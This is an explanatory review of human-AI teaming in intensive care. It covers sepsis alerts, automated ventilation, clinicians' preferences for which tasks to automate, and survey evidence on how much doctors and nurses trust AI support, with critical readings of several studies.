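# Human-AI teaming in critical care: how clinicians perceive and work with AI support

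## What does an intensive care unit use AI for, and what does teaming mean?

Human-AI teaming in critical care means arranging intensive care work so that clinicians and an AI system each do part of a task and depend on each other's output. An intensive care unit (ICU) treats patients whose organs are failing or may soon fail, with continuous monitoring and few patients per nurse. Developers have built AI software for these units that warns of deterioration, proposes treatments, adjusts breathing machines, and drafts or summarises records. Doctors and nurses remain responsible for the patient whatever the software produces, so its value depends heavily on how they respond to it.

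### The unit and its day

An intensivist, a doctor who specialises in intensive care, leads the medical team. Residents, who are in specialist training, do much of the hour-to-hour medical work. Teaching hospitals also have fellows, who have finished a residency and are training further. A bedside nurse looks after one or a few patients for the whole shift, gives the drugs, charts the measurements and is often the first to notice a change.

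The team plans the day on the morning round. Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, joined six teams on their rounds in four hospitals of a large academic system. Each team had four to ten people, often including a pharmacist and a respiratory therapist, who went from patient to patient and reviewed five to ten in about two hours. Nurses and trainees reported on each patient and proposed a plan, which a senior clinician approved after discussion. German rounds are much quicker, with intensivists reporting an average of 4.3 minutes per patient in *Structure and concept of ICU rounds*, a survey covering 390 units. An AI display that takes two minutes to read might fit into the longer rounds, but it would take up nearly half the time for each patient in the German ones.

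Between rounds, data constantly arrive in different places: heart rate, blood pressure and oxygen saturation from the monitors, pressures and volumes from the ventilator (the breathing machine), laboratory results, and urine output. *How do Clinicians Use Electronic Health Records for Respiratory Support Decisions*, based on 35 hours of observation in two ICUs, describes doctors piecing together fragments of the electronic record on their own before the round, then using workarounds when the team needed to look at the information together.

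Hieber, Schiessl and colleagues (2026), in *Decision volume and temporal workload structure as dissociable correlates of fatigue*, shadowed five doctors in a German surgical ICU through 38 twelve-hour shifts and counted 17,953 decisions. The median was 474 per shift, or roughly one every 90 seconds. About 90% were small, such as stopping a routine drug. Most of the rest were medium, such as removing a breathing tube after a successful trial of unassisted breathing, and only eight counted as large. The sample was tiny, with five doctors in one unit, and the researchers devised the severity score without validating it, so the exact figures are not a reliable guide to other units. Even at half that rate, doctors could not stop to consult a separate tool about each decision.

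Many of these decisions, including those about sepsis, are also uncertain. *Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care* (Żerdziński, Janiec and colleagues, 2025) describes clinicians who must anticipate rapid deterioration and weigh the benefits of more organ support against its harms, often with too few staff.

### One patient, two treatments

Researchers in this field have studied sepsis more than any other condition. Sepsis is organ dysfunction caused by the body's disordered response to an infection. Sivaraman and colleagues took one patient's case from MIMIC-IV, a large database of real ICU records, and gave her the pseudonym Heather Thompson. She is in her fifties and eight hours into her ICU stay. Her blood pressure is low, which could be due to sepsis, liver failure or both, and she is passing no urine.

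Her doctor can give intravenous fluid, which adds volume to the circulation, or a vasopressor, a drug such as noradrenaline that raises blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels. Excess fluid can collect in the lungs, and vasopressors can contribute to irregular heart rhythms. Other illnesses, such as heart failure or kidney injury, restrict the options further. The clinicians who treated this patient gave up to a litre of fluid and no vasopressor, but another competent team might well have given noradrenaline.

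Guidelines give clinicians only limited help. In the Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026), an international panel suggests giving at least 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours, or about two litres for a 70-kilogram adult. It suggests adding a vasopressor if blood pressure stays low, but rates the certainty of the evidence as low for the fluid and very low for the order of treatment. For patients whose circulation is still poor after that much fluid, the panel suggests "either a liberal or a restrictive" fluid strategy, depending on the patient and the hospital.

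A large trial, ARISE FLUIDS (Peake, Macdonald and colleagues, 2026), has since compared the two approaches directly. It randomised 1,000 emergency department patients with septic shock, the form of sepsis in which blood pressure falls dangerously. One group received a vasopressor at once and little further fluid, while the other received more fluid first and vasopressors later if needed. Median fluid volumes over 24 hours were 1,140 and 2,248 millilitres respectively. Patients in both groups spent a median of 76 of the next 90 days alive and out of hospital, but fluid on the lungs was rarer with early vasopressors (0.6% against 5.0%). These patients were at the start of treatment, so the result applies only loosely to someone days into an ICU stay.

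An average difference of zero could mean that the choice between fluid and vasopressors rarely matters much, or that fluid is better for some patients and vasopressors for others, and the effects cancel out. Developers of AI for sepsis treatment are in effect relying on the second explanation, and hope to learn from thousands of past records which patients do better with which treatment. If the first explanation is right, even an excellent model can do little to improve this choice.

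### Four kinds of tool

An early warning system estimates a patient's risk of deterioration and alerts staff when the risk passes a threshold. TREWS, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, does this for sepsis throughout hospitals, including ICUs. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes a study of more than 590,000 patient encounters in which hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they left it unaddressed. However, staff chose which alerts to act on, so the gap may partly reflect differences between the patients. The same review reports much weaker results for the widely used Epic Sepsis Model, which caught 33% of sepsis cases in an independent validation. Only 12% of its alerts were correct, which can lead to alert fatigue, where staff respond less because many alerts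 are false or tell them nothing new.

AI can recommend treatments as well as predict risk. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) studied when doctors should add vasopressin, a second vasopressor, for patients already on noradrenaline. They used reinforcement learning to search recorded sequences of patient states, treatments and outcomes for the rule with the best expected result. The data covered 14,453 patients in 232 hospitals. According to Lesnick's summary, 87% of patients would have received vasopressin under the model's rule, compared with the 31% who received it from clinicians, and patients whose treatment matched the rule had lower odds of dying in hospital (adjusted odds ratio 0.81). This is an association in old records, and no doctor in the study saw the model's advice. Natalie Achamallah, a critical care physician, said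 in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* that the study does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

Early warnings and treatment recommendations are both clinical decision support, software that gives a clinician patient-specific information or advice and leaves the decision to the clinician. Some devices go further and adjust treatment themselves. INTELLiVENT-ASV, a closed-loop ventilator mode, measures oxygen in the blood and carbon dioxide in the breath and continually resets the breathing support to keep both within target ranges. According to The Bottom Line's *ACTiVE*, it calculates the size and rate of breaths from formulas for the work of breathing, and staff can override its presets at any time. Most people would therefore consider it a borderline case of AI, but the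 evidence for it is better than for most ICU AI. *Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,201 patients in seven ICUs. Patients on the automated mode had a median of 16.7 days alive and off the ventilator in the first 28, against 16.3 with careful manual care, which was not a significant difference. Ventilation quality was better with the automated mode, but The Bottom Line notes that it was measured in only 13% of patients.

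Language models, which produce text from text, can summarise a record or answer a clinical question. The best recent example of summarising is *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, which covers several departments of a Dutch academic hospital and is not specific to the ICU. Eight clinicians compared 292 pairs of summaries without knowing which were AI-generated. The AI-generated summaries were less complete, more concise and about equally correct, and reviewers rejected 3.1% of them as untrustworthy. On answering clinical questions, *Large Language Models in Critical Care Medicine* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) found 41 papers, nearly all of them retrospective. Many tested ChatGPT-3.5 or GPT-4, so their scores are now mostly out of date. *A pragmatic risk-stratified framework for using large language models in intensive care* places drafting notes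 in its lowest risk tier and would limit drug dosing and ventilator adjustment to supervised research or pilots.

### How much of this has reached the bedside

Published studies suggest that intensive care units use AI very little. Berkhout, van Wijngaarden and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalization of Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Intensive Care Unit*, reviewed 1,263 studies of AI for adult ICUs and rated each on a nine-level readiness scale adapted from NASA. About 74% had not gone beyond a prototype. Only 25 studies, or 2%, had put a model into a clinical setting. Five of those ran the model without showing staff the results, five tested whether it was feasible to use, and fifteen tested whether it worked. None had reached the top level, integration into routine practice, and no study had put a language model or a reinforcement learning model into the clinical workflow.

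Researchers most often built models to predict mortality, which was the aim of a third of the studies at earlier stages. None of the 25 that reached a ward predicted mortality, and about half of them analysed video or images.

The 2% is not a reliable estimate of the share of ICUs that use AI, because the search ended in June 2024 and the reviewers excluded models whose scope extended beyond the ICU. That exclusion leaves out hospital-wide sepsis alerts, which are probably the AI that an ICU nurse is most likely to have encountered. Still, later reviews also suggest that routine use is limited. Żerdziński and colleagues, who searched in December 2025, found no evidence of routine, regulated decision support in ICUs across 34 systematic reviews. Their review could also miss recent adoption, because it relies on earlier reviews.

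### What teaming means

Teaming requires clinicians and AI to depend on each other, so putting an accurate model beside a competent doctor is not enough to make a team. *Collaborative intelligence for intensive care units* (See, 2021) describes what each can contribute. AI can watch many channels of data without tiring, and clinicians can audit the AI for bias, supply information it lacks and explain its results to families.

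A human-AI team can divide a task through augmentation or automation. In augmentation, both contribute and neither does the task alone. In automation, the AI performs the task without human input, and people step in only when something goes wrong. These terms describe tasks more than products. For example, a closed-loop ventilator automates the minute-to-minute settings, but staff choose the targets.

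Overreliance means following AI advice that is wrong. For example, a doctor would be overrelying on a tool if they followed its recommendation to give Heather Thompson another litre of fluid when her lungs were already filling. Automation bias is the tendency that produces such errors. Underreliance means rejecting advice that is right. The definitions of overreliance and underreliance assume that somebody knows the right answer. Researchers can ensure this by putting a plainly dangerous recommendation in a test case, but they usually cannot for an ordinary choice between fluid and a vasopressor. Sivaraman and colleagues point out that some treatment strategies lead to lower mortality than others, but that the clinician cannot necessarily know which at the time. Researchers studying such a choice can record whether doctors followed the advice, but often cannot tell whether they should have.

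Complementarity, the most demanding of these terms, means that a human and an AI together perform better than either does alone. If a doctor is right in 80 of 100 cases and a model is right in 85, the two together must get at least 86 right to be complementary. If they get 83 right, the model has helped the doctor, but the hospital would have gotten more cases right by following the model alone.

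### From levels of automation to shared work

An older tradition in engineering treated the division of work between people and computers as a matter of degree. Its best-known version is the ten-level scale that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens set out in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000). At the lowest level, the computer offers no help. At successive levels in the middle, it suggests one option, carries out that option if the person approves, or carries it out unless the person objects in time. At the highest level, it acts without any human input. A system can sit at different levels for four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A sepsis alert is highly automated for the first two functions and barely automated for the others, while a closed-loop ventilator is highly automated for all four, within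 the targets that staff set.

The scale is still useful for describing a device, but less useful for predicting whether the device will help, so research has moved on. Sivaraman and colleagues trace this shift. When decision support ran on rules written by experts, researchers asked how much to automate. Machine learning then produced models that were accurate but fallible, so researchers began asking when people should rely on them. Experiments with explanations and displays of uncertainty had mixed results, and trained clinicians kept reporting that the tools flagged patients who were irrelevant or whom they already knew about. Such tools tend to be most accurate on straightforward cases, where an expert needs them least. Some researchers now try to support the clinician's reasoning instead, for example by showing what is unusual about a patient or what other doctors did in similar cases.

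Bienefeld, Keller and Grote (2024), in *Human-AI Teaming in Critical Care*, warn that pilots who move from flying to supervising can lose track of the situation and, in time, lose their skill. They cite the crash of Air France 447 as an example. More capable machines may therefore need more expert people around them, which is hard to show on a scale where the human share shrinks as the machine's grows. The paper's own four-level scale allows for humans who improve the AI's performance.

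Teaming is less of a break from the older model than it can sound, since Parasuraman and colleagues already let the level of automation vary by function. But their scale leaves out how people and AI affect each other's work. An early warning model, for example, uses measurements that nurses chart, so its risk estimate is out of date if a nurse charts late. If an alert prompts the nurse to take new measurements, the estimate changes, and the doctor's plan may change too.

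## Which tasks would staff give to AI, and which would they keep?

Intensive care staff would gladly hand over data monitoring and most of the paperwork. They would accept advice on diagnosis and treatment as long as they kept the final say, but they want no AI in their conversations with patients. Bienefeld and colleagues found this by questioning both ICU staff and the people who build AI for ICUs. It is useful to question both groups because *Sketching AI Concepts with Capabilities and Examples* (2024), an account of design workshops on AI for critical care, describes data scientists who think of products that users do not want and clinicians who think of products that nobody can build.

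### How the study worked

Bienefeld first watched ICU staff in six units, for 30 morning shifts of eight and a half hours each. The team used her notes to identify six core tasks: monitoring patient data, documenting, analysing medical data such as test results and images, prescribing, diagnosing, and interacting with patients.

The team then ran a Delphi survey, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and answer again. Nineteen data scientists from universities and medical technology companies took part. For each task, they chose the level of human-AI teaming they thought was technically best, and said separately whether AI should be used at all, given the social and ethical issues. The researchers counted agreement above 70% as consensus and stopped after the third round, when every task had reached it.

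In interviews of 60 to 90 minutes, 25 physicians and 36 nurses discussed how they imagined working with AI and who should be in control and accountable.

The data scientists chose between four levels:

- Level 1: AI cannot significantly improve on what people do.
- Level 2: AI improves human performance, but the task always needs a human.
- Level 3: AI could do the task alone, but human input makes the result more reliable.
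- Level 4: AI does the task without human input, and people act as troubleshooters.

Levels 2 and 3 are both augmentation, and level 4 is automation.

| Task | Data scientists' choice | Agreement in round 3 | Said AI should be used | What clinicians wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Level 4 | 73% | 92% | Automation, if they no longer have to watch the AI |
| Documentation | Level 3 | 91% | 100% | AI writes and staff check for errors |
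| Data analysis | Level 3 | 100% | 92% | Predictions that they are free to ignore |
| Prescribing | Level 2 | 91% | 92% | Advice, but no treatment started by AI |
| Diagnosis | Level 2 | 91% | 53% | Support, with the final decision theirs |
| Patient interaction | Level 1 | 91% | 0% | No AI |

### What lay behind the choices

Monitoring was the only task the data scientists would fully automate. One compared it to weather forecasting, where there are far too many data points for a person to interpret. Another saw little danger in occasional failures, because "it's not that patients will die from this", but in intensive care a missed fall in blood pressure can kill. The nurses were more demanding, and one complained that staff still have to do the monitoring themselves alongside current AI systems, which doubles the effort and leaves less time for the patient.

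The clinicians wanted to hand over at least as much documentation to AI as the data scientists did. A senior physician described residents staying in the unit for hours after their shifts to do what amounted to office work. Ideally, staff would only check AI-written documents for mistakes. These checks would still need to be thorough, since reviewers in the Dutch study of discharge summaries found a few of the AI-generated ones untrustworthy.

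For data analysis, a nurse gave the example of predicting delirium, a state of acute confusion, early enough to prevent it. But clinicians insisted on staying "in the driver's seat" and deciding for themselves whether to follow the AI's advice. This sounds closer to level 2 than to level 3, which the data scientists chose.

Clinicians saw two uses for AI in treatment decisions. One was checking for drug interactions and intolerances, where a resident thought that people make more errors than machines. The other was helping to decide whether a treatment still makes sense, given the patient's prognosis and likely quality of life. A nurse thought that AI would make such decisions more objective. This second use carries a risk that the interviewees did not mention. If doctors withdrew treatment from patients they expected to die, those patients died, and a model trained on their records will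 learn that such patients have no chance.

Hardly anyone wanted AI to deal with patients directly. One of the data scientists thought it could technically help, but all of them said it should not be used. A nurse hoped that using AI for other tasks would free up time to talk to patients and their relatives in peace. Bienefeld and colleagues suggest using AI indirectly, to help staff prepare for difficult conversations.

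### The disagreement over diagnosis

Nearly all the data scientists agreed that AI could support diagnosis with a human in the lead, but they split 53% to 47% on whether it should. Some opponents pointed to unsolved problems of bias, transparency and equity. Others thought diagnosis was the core of being a doctor, and that AI would take away the reason people chose the profession.

The clinicians all accepted AI support in diagnosis, provided that they made the final decision. None of them mentioned biased algorithms as a concern. A senior physician was more concerned about human bias, and hoped that AI would help with rare diseases. Clinicians did fear standardised care. One nurse pointed out that one patient feels fine with a blood pressure of 60 while another is already flat on the floor.

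The worries about bias and standardised care overlap, because a model that is biased against a group of patients gives them advice that suits other people, which is also what the nurse objected to. But keeping the final say helps clinicians much more against standardised care than against bias. A clinician can notice that advice does not fit the person in the bed, which comparing averages would not reveal. Finding bias requires comparing error rates across thousands of patients, which data scientists can do but a clinician who sees a handful at a time cannot.

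Bienefeld and colleagues report that no clinician worried about themselves when discussing diagnosis. This does not rule out concerns about status, because few people will tell an interviewer that they are worried about their own standing. When discussing patient contact, one nurse said that it would be incredibly hard if the job became a matter of operating the AI. The data scientists may have been right that clinicians would mind losing part of their work, but wrong about which part.

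### How much weight the figures can bear

The agreement figures do not fit a panel of 19, because no whole number of people out of 19 gives 63.6% or 72.7%. The paper refers to "two experts (18.2%)" and "one expert (9.1%)", which implies eleven respondents. The other figures for the levels are also elevenths: 63.6% is seven of eleven, 72.7% is eight and 81.8% is nine. The paper repeatedly prints 90.1%, apparently a slip for 90.9%, or ten of eleven.

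The percentages on whether AI should be used are based on different numbers of respondents. "All but one expert (92%)" fits a group of 12 or 13, while the 53 to 47 split fits ten against nine in the full panel of 19. The paper reports that nobody dropped out, and it quotes 13 different experts, so more than eleven people must have taken part in some of the survey. The paper does not explain why answers are missing.

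This matters most for monitoring. If eleven people answered, seven chose full automation in each of the first two rounds, short of the 70% threshold, and eight chose it in the third. The consensus for fully automating an ICU task would then depend on one person who changed their mind after seeing what the majority thought. Bienefeld and colleagues acknowledge that Delphi surveys can produce conformity in this way. One changed vote would also reverse the split over diagnosis.

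The study reports no figures for clinicians on most tasks. The researchers describe asking the data scientists to choose levels, but do not describe asking the clinicians to do so. The finding that both groups preferred the same levels for most tasks is therefore the researchers' interpretation of the interviews. This interpretation is reasonable, but it cannot show how many nurses or doctors hold each view. Surveys of trust would be needed to measure that.

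The study is also old by AI standards, since *Human-AI Teaming in Intensive Care* (Bienefeld, Keller and Grote, 2023) had already reported the data scientists' answers by June 2023. One expert wanted humans always involved in diagnosis because AI systems were "far too narrow" for it, which is a poor reason now that general-purpose models exist. The objections about accountability and human contact hold up better because they never depended on how capable the AI was. Everyone in the study was predicting what would happen or saying what they wanted, and people often change their minds about a tool once they have worked with it.

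### What this division would do to the jobs

In *AI Interventions to Alleviate Healthcare Shortages and Enhance Work Conditions*, Bienefeld, Keller and Grote (2025) assumed the preferred levels and predicted how ICU work would change. They combined the observations from the 30 shifts with interviews of 12 senior doctors and nurses, then compared work with and without AI on five characteristics: autonomy, variety of skills, flexibility, opportunities to solve problems, and the chance to do varied tasks from start to finish.

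Nurses would gain the most autonomy. At present, a nurse who can see that a patient needs a drug may have to wait for a physician to authorise it. With AI to analyse the data, nurses could make more of these decisions, although this would require changes to their training and legal responsibilities. A nurse who suspects a coming complication could also consult the AI's analysis before raising it with a doctor. Physicians would keep their autonomy in diagnosis and prescribing, but might lose some in data analysis, where the AI would do more of the work.

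Automated monitoring would let nurses leave the bedside for a while without missing an emergency. The head nurse who described feeling "tethered" to the patient's bed all day would welcome that. But nurses do much of their problem-solving while monitoring, and they would need to find opportunities for it in other tasks. For both professions, automating large parts of monitoring, documentation and analysis could break up work that people now do from start to finish.

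The tasks that staff would most like to hand over give them knowledge they use in the decisions they want to keep. A nurse who has watched a patient's blood pressure drift down all morning knows something that a summary may leave out, and a doctor who has not read the test results has less basis for judging the AI's advice. Staff could also lose skill over the years if they hand over these tasks.

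The 2025 study did not introduce any AI or measure anyone's stress with it, so it does not support the paper's conclusion that it "demonstrates" AI's capacity to reduce stress and improve working conditions. The sample is also probably smaller than the roughly 559 professionals reported. With 14 to 20 people on each of 30 shifts, there were 420 to 600 attendances, so the total may well count the same people several times. The predictions are still useful as a list of effects to look for when a unit does introduce AI.

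### A flowchart for choosing the level

Bienefeld and colleagues turned their results into a flowchart for hospital managers. Managers could apply it, for example, to software that recommends noradrenaline doses for patients like Heather Thompson, the woman with possible sepsis and low blood pressure.

The managers first ask whether there are ethical or social objections to using AI for the task. The interviews suggest few, as long as a doctor decides. Next they ask whether the AI is almost perfectly reliable. If it were, the flowchart would lead to level 4, and the software would set the dose itself. Reliability would be hard even to establish in this case, because competent teams disagree about how to treat such a patient.

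The managers then ask whether doctors can interpret the output. Clinicians in the interviews did not need to understand the algorithm, but Thompson's doctor should be able to see which measurements led to the recommendation and judge whether it makes sense for her. If so, level 2 or 3 is suitable. The data scientists preferred level 2 for prescribing, so the doctor would read the recommendation, decide on a dose and remain responsible for it.

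If the doctor cannot interpret the output but is accountable, the hospital should stay at level 1 or not use the software. Level 2 or 3 becomes acceptable again if accountability has moved to someone else, such as the developer.

That last branch is hard to defend on safety grounds. Moving accountability to the developer protects the doctor and may give the developer a reason to build something better. But it wouldn't make Thompson's treatment safer, because she would get a dose that nobody at her bedside could check.

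### Should reliable AI run without human control?

Bienefeld and colleagues' most contestable recommendation is that hospitals consider level 4 for AI that is very reliable but that staff cannot properly understand or control.

There is a serious argument for this. Suppose a system is right 99 times in 100, and its supervisor cannot tell the one error from the 99 correct outputs. Whenever the supervisor overrules the system, there is a 99% chance that the output was correct. Supervision of this kind takes time and makes the results worse, although it does mean that someone can be blamed for errors.

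But the recommendation goes further than the argument supports. The paper describes the required reliability as "near perfect (human-level or above)", and these are very different standards. If doctors are right in 80 of 100 cases, a human-level model is wrong in 20. The argument that supervision is pointless is much weaker at that error rate, particularly if the doctor and the model make different mistakes.

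Level 4 also keeps people as troubleshooters, but it is unclear how they could troubleshoot a system that, by assumption, they can neither understand nor control. Bienefeld and colleagues support this step by citing Endsley's 2017 review, *From Here to Autonomy*, but the review gives at least as much reason to worry about it. Endsley describes a conundrum in which people become less aware of what is happening, and less able to take over, as automation becomes more reliable. In response, Endsley proposes designing interfaces and forms of control that help people step in when needed.

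A system that performs well on average can still have failures concentrated in one kind of patient. Somebody has to notice these failures and be able to stop the system.

A hospital can reasonably automate a task that staff cannot follow in detail if the system detects its own failures and falls back to a safe state. Staff must also be able to take over at once. They need an off switch and the skill to do the task by hand, but they don't need to understand the algorithm or have its every action explained.

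### A task that machines already do

Closed-loop ventilation comes close to meeting these conditions. INTELLiVENT-ASV, the automated mode introduced earlier, changes a patient's treatment from breath to breath without anyone approving each change. One resident in the interviews said that a system must not start a therapy by itself, which is not far from what this mode does. Yet it is the default mode in the ICU of University Hospital Zurich, where one of the interview study's authors works. Objections to automated treatment may depend a good deal on whether people picture a machine starting a new drug or fine-tuning a treatment that a doctor has already started.

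ACTiVE is the newest large trial of this mode. According to The Bottom Line, staff chose targets to suit the patient's condition, such as stricter carbon dioxide limits after a brain injury, and the machine adjusted the settings to meet them. The machine also reduced its support step by step to see whether patients could breathe for themselves, and restored the earlier level if they got into trouble. It made these small, frequent adjustments at level 4, within limits that staff had set. Clinicians made the decision with the largest consequences, which was when to take the breathing tube out.

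People also have to decide which patients are suitable, because a ventilator that adjusts oxygen according to a false reading will make the wrong adjustment. The trial excluded patients with unreliable oxygen readings, such as those with carbon monoxide poisoning.

*Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days* reports that automation did not significantly shorten the time patients spent on a ventilator. Survivors spent 3.3 days on the ventilator with automation and 2.6 with manual care, a difference that could be due to chance. Mortality at 28 days was 37.2% with automation and 36.5% with manual care. Severe lack of oxygen was less common with automation (16.0% against 21.1%), but this difference was no longer significant once the investigators allowed for the number of outcomes they had tested. In the trial protocol, *Effect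 of Automated Closed-loop ventilation versus convenTional VEntilation*, the investigators had hypothesised that automation would shorten time on the ventilator. An earlier meta-analysis had also favoured closed-loop systems, though mostly on the basis of small studies or units with variable practices, according to NEJM Clinician, a commentary service for doctors.

The trial's results are compatible with anything from a 14% lower to a 25% higher risk of death, so The Bottom Line is slightly generous in concluding that the trial establishes the safety of automated modes. A fairer conclusion is that automation did about as well as careful manual care by teams with a strong interest in ventilation. It might do better in a hospital with fewer staff or less expertise, but the trial did not test this.

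Automation that only matches the results staff get would still be useful if it reduced their work. In a 2013 trial of 24 patients with severe lung injury, *Comparison of an entirely automated ventilation mode, Intellivent-ASV, with conventional ventilation*, staff made a median of 2 manual adjustments in 48 hours with the automated mode and 17 without it. The trial was small, and making fewer adjustments does not necessarily mean paying less attention.

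In *Differing Visual Behavior Between Inexperienced and Experienced Critical Care Nurses*, Buehler, Herling and colleagues (2021) fitted 28 nurses at University Hospital Zurich with eye-tracking glasses for about an hour each while they cared for a patient on the ventilator's automated mode. The nurses spent a median of 13% of the time looking at the ventilator, mainly at the conventional settings and numbers and little at the panels that show what the automation is doing. Nurses with more than a year's experience of the mode were less afraid of making mistakes with it, and looked at the oxygen panel for longer.

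The study did not include a comparison with conventional ventilation, so it cannot show whether automation reduced the amount of monitoring. Buehler and colleagues suggest that the nurses' habits may reflect familiarity or a lack of trust, and recommend more training with the new panels. But the conventional numbers include the pressure and volume of the breaths the patient actually gets. A nurse who watches them is checking the machine by its results, which is a sensible way to supervise a system whose reasoning is hard to follow. It is also work that the nurses in the interviews had hoped automation would spare them.

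## What do intensive-care doctors and nurses think of AI support?

Most intensive-care doctors favour AI support and say they would use it, but far fewer staff say they would trust it with their sickest patients. Nurses, whom researchers have surveyed less, would accept help with paperwork, calculations and heavy work as long as they can override the AI.

These findings come from different questions. A doctor can have a favorable general attitude to AI in medicine and still doubt a particular patient's risk score, or believe the score and not act on it, perhaps because another patient needs the bed. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a study of dermatologists, separates trust, the belief that a system is reliable, from reliance, the actual use of its recommendations. Researchers can ask about attitudes, trust and willingness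 to act in a questionnaire, but they have to watch people work to measure reliance.

### General attitudes

*Attitude and perception toward artificial intelligence among German physicians* (Giebel, Raszke and colleagues, 2026) analysed 445 questionnaires from late 2024 and found that about 81% of German physicians with intensive care experience were positive about AI in medicine. They were less positive about AI in general, averaging 3.6 out of 5 on a standard attitude scale. Only 23% had knowingly used AI at work, so most answered without that experience. About 8% of the physicians contacted replied, and 92% of those analysed held senior posts.

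A multinational survey by Theilen, Kramer and colleagues (2026), *Perceptions on artificial intelligence among anaesthesia and intensive care professionals*, found an even higher figure, with 95% of 510 respondents willing to use AI decision support. The figure falls to about 75% without those who only "somewhat" agreed. However, 68% would refuse a system whose rule was not transparently reproducible. At least 63% must therefore have given both answers, so most respondents were willing only on a condition that would be hard for many current models to meet. Many respondents (81%) also feared that staff would come to accept AI recommendations without reflection.

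The survey was published in July 2026, but people answered it in the first half of 2023. About two-thirds of respondents had come across closed-loop ventilation, and only two mentioned language models. The organisers emailed nearly 39,000 subscribers of a European professional society, and those who chose to respond were probably unusually interested in AI. Only half of the respondents were certified in intensive care.

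### From a favourable view to a decision

An older Dutch survey shows that a doctor's favourable view of AI can reveal little about what the doctor would do. In 2021, two university hospitals were preparing to introduce Pacmed Critical, software that predicts whether a patient will die or return to the ICU within seven days of leaving it. Van der Meijden, de Hond and colleagues (2023), in *Intensive Care Unit Physicians' Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Based Clinical Decision Support Tools*, questioned 64 of the 93 ICU physicians there. Of these, 92% thought such a tool could be of value and 91% were willing to consult it before discharging a patient, but only 41% agreed that AI understood their work well enough to support them.

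The researchers also asked what predicted risk would make a physician keep a patient in the ICU. The median answer was 40% in Leiden and 20% in Amsterdam, where two intensivists had helped to develop the tool. But only about 5% of patients die or return within the week, and the tool's predictions cluster around that figure. A Leiden physician who waited for a 40% risk would almost never change a decision because of the tool. Nobody had told the respondents how rare the outcome was, and they might have chosen lower thresholds had they known.

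Even if physicians believe a risk score, it may not decide whether they discharge a patient. Several said they would accept a high risk of readmission if the discharge freed a bed for someone such as a liver-transplant patient. Another would accept a high risk of readmission but not of death, and the tool combined the two risks in one number.

### Trust and the sickest patients

The most detailed recent evidence on trust comes from Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 57 clinicians between February and April 2025 and interviewed 11. Of those surveyed, 39 worked in ICUs, 13 in emergency departments and five elsewhere. The respondents included doctors, nurses, pharmacists and advanced practice providers, such as nurse practitioners. The researchers recruited through email lists,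 posters, meetings and word of mouth, and could not calculate a response rate.

Respondents rated their trust in AI recommendations for four kinds of patient:

| Patient | Would somewhat or strongly trust AI |
|---|---|
| Stable, on a ward | 43 of 57 (75%) |
| Deteriorating, on a ward | 27 of 57 (47%) |
| Critically ill, in an ICU | 25 of 57 (44%) |
| In an emergency department, not yet diagnosed | 25 of 57 (44%) |

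Trust was significantly higher for stable patients than for each of the other three groups, which did not differ significantly from one another. Severity may not fully explain this, because an undiagnosed emergency patient is not necessarily very ill. Patients in the other three groups all have a condition that is changing or unclear.

Darla and colleagues think clinicians want more human judgement when the stakes are higher. That is plausible. In support, they cite a nurse who trusts AI "only 50%" and still works through the reasoning, but the nurse's remark does not mention how ill the patient is.

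Clinicians may be right to have little trust in AI for the sickest patients. These patients' organs affect one another, their treatment changes the measurements a model uses, and the model may have learned from few patients like them. One emergency physician complained of "a ridiculous amount" of garbage in recorded vital signs. A mistake can also kill an unstable patient before anyone corrects it.

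But the same answer could reflect underreliance, because whether clinicians should follow the AI depends on how its accuracy compares with theirs. Suppose doctors make the right decision for 90 of 100 stable patients and 60 of 100 critically ill ones, while a model is right for 85 and 70. Staff would be correct to say that the model is more reliable for stable patients, but following it would improve their decisions only for the critically ill and would make their decisions for stable patients worse.

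The Emory figures are not enough to distinguish between these explanations, because the researchers asked about AI recommendations in general and not about a specific tool whose accuracy could be checked. To distinguish them, the researchers would need to compare clinicians' stated trust with what they did in cases where the right answer was known.

A small part of the study suggests that clinicians may want AI help with some very sick patients. Five doctors and advanced practice providers discussed a 54-year-old man with septic shock. They were sceptical of AI advice on his first fluids and on antibiotics in an uncomplicated case, where protocols already exist. They were more open to it for later fluids, the choice of vasopressor and steroids, often only if they trusted the data. Five people are too few to establish a pattern, but it makes sense to want a second opinion on decisions that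 protocols don't cover.

This complicates the researchers' proposal that hospitals start with lower-acuity uses, where trust is highest, and extend AI to sicker patients later. A hospital may want to find software faults where they do less harm, but good results in stable patients are weak evidence that a model works in unstable ones. If staff carry their trust over to unstable patients, the hospital will have taught them to overrely on the model. At Emory, 79% of respondents agreed that overreliance on AI poses a risk to patients.

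### Which alerts the Emory staff preferred

In the interviews, Darla and colleagues showed all 11 participants three pairs of mock alerts based on PRECISE, a trial in which an algorithm looks for patients with infections who might do better on a balanced salt solution than on ordinary saline. An alert then suggests that the clinician change the order.

In the first pair, one alert had buttons to accept or reject the change of fluid. The other was a notice that the software had already ordered the new fluid, and the clinician had to cancel the order to go back to the previous one. Ten of the 11 preferred the first alert. The researchers describe this as a preference for "opt-in" alerts, but staff could opt into the change of treatment, not the alert itself, so the result is poor evidence that they want alerts to appear only on request.

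Seven preferred an alert with a fuller rationale and a link to the research, while two wanted a short message with a link. Eight preferred an alert that did not mention AI. An ICU physician said people are "burnt out by the term". Leaving out the term might make an alert more welcome, but doctors have good reason to check a model's output differently from a guideline. To do that, they need to know which one they are reading.

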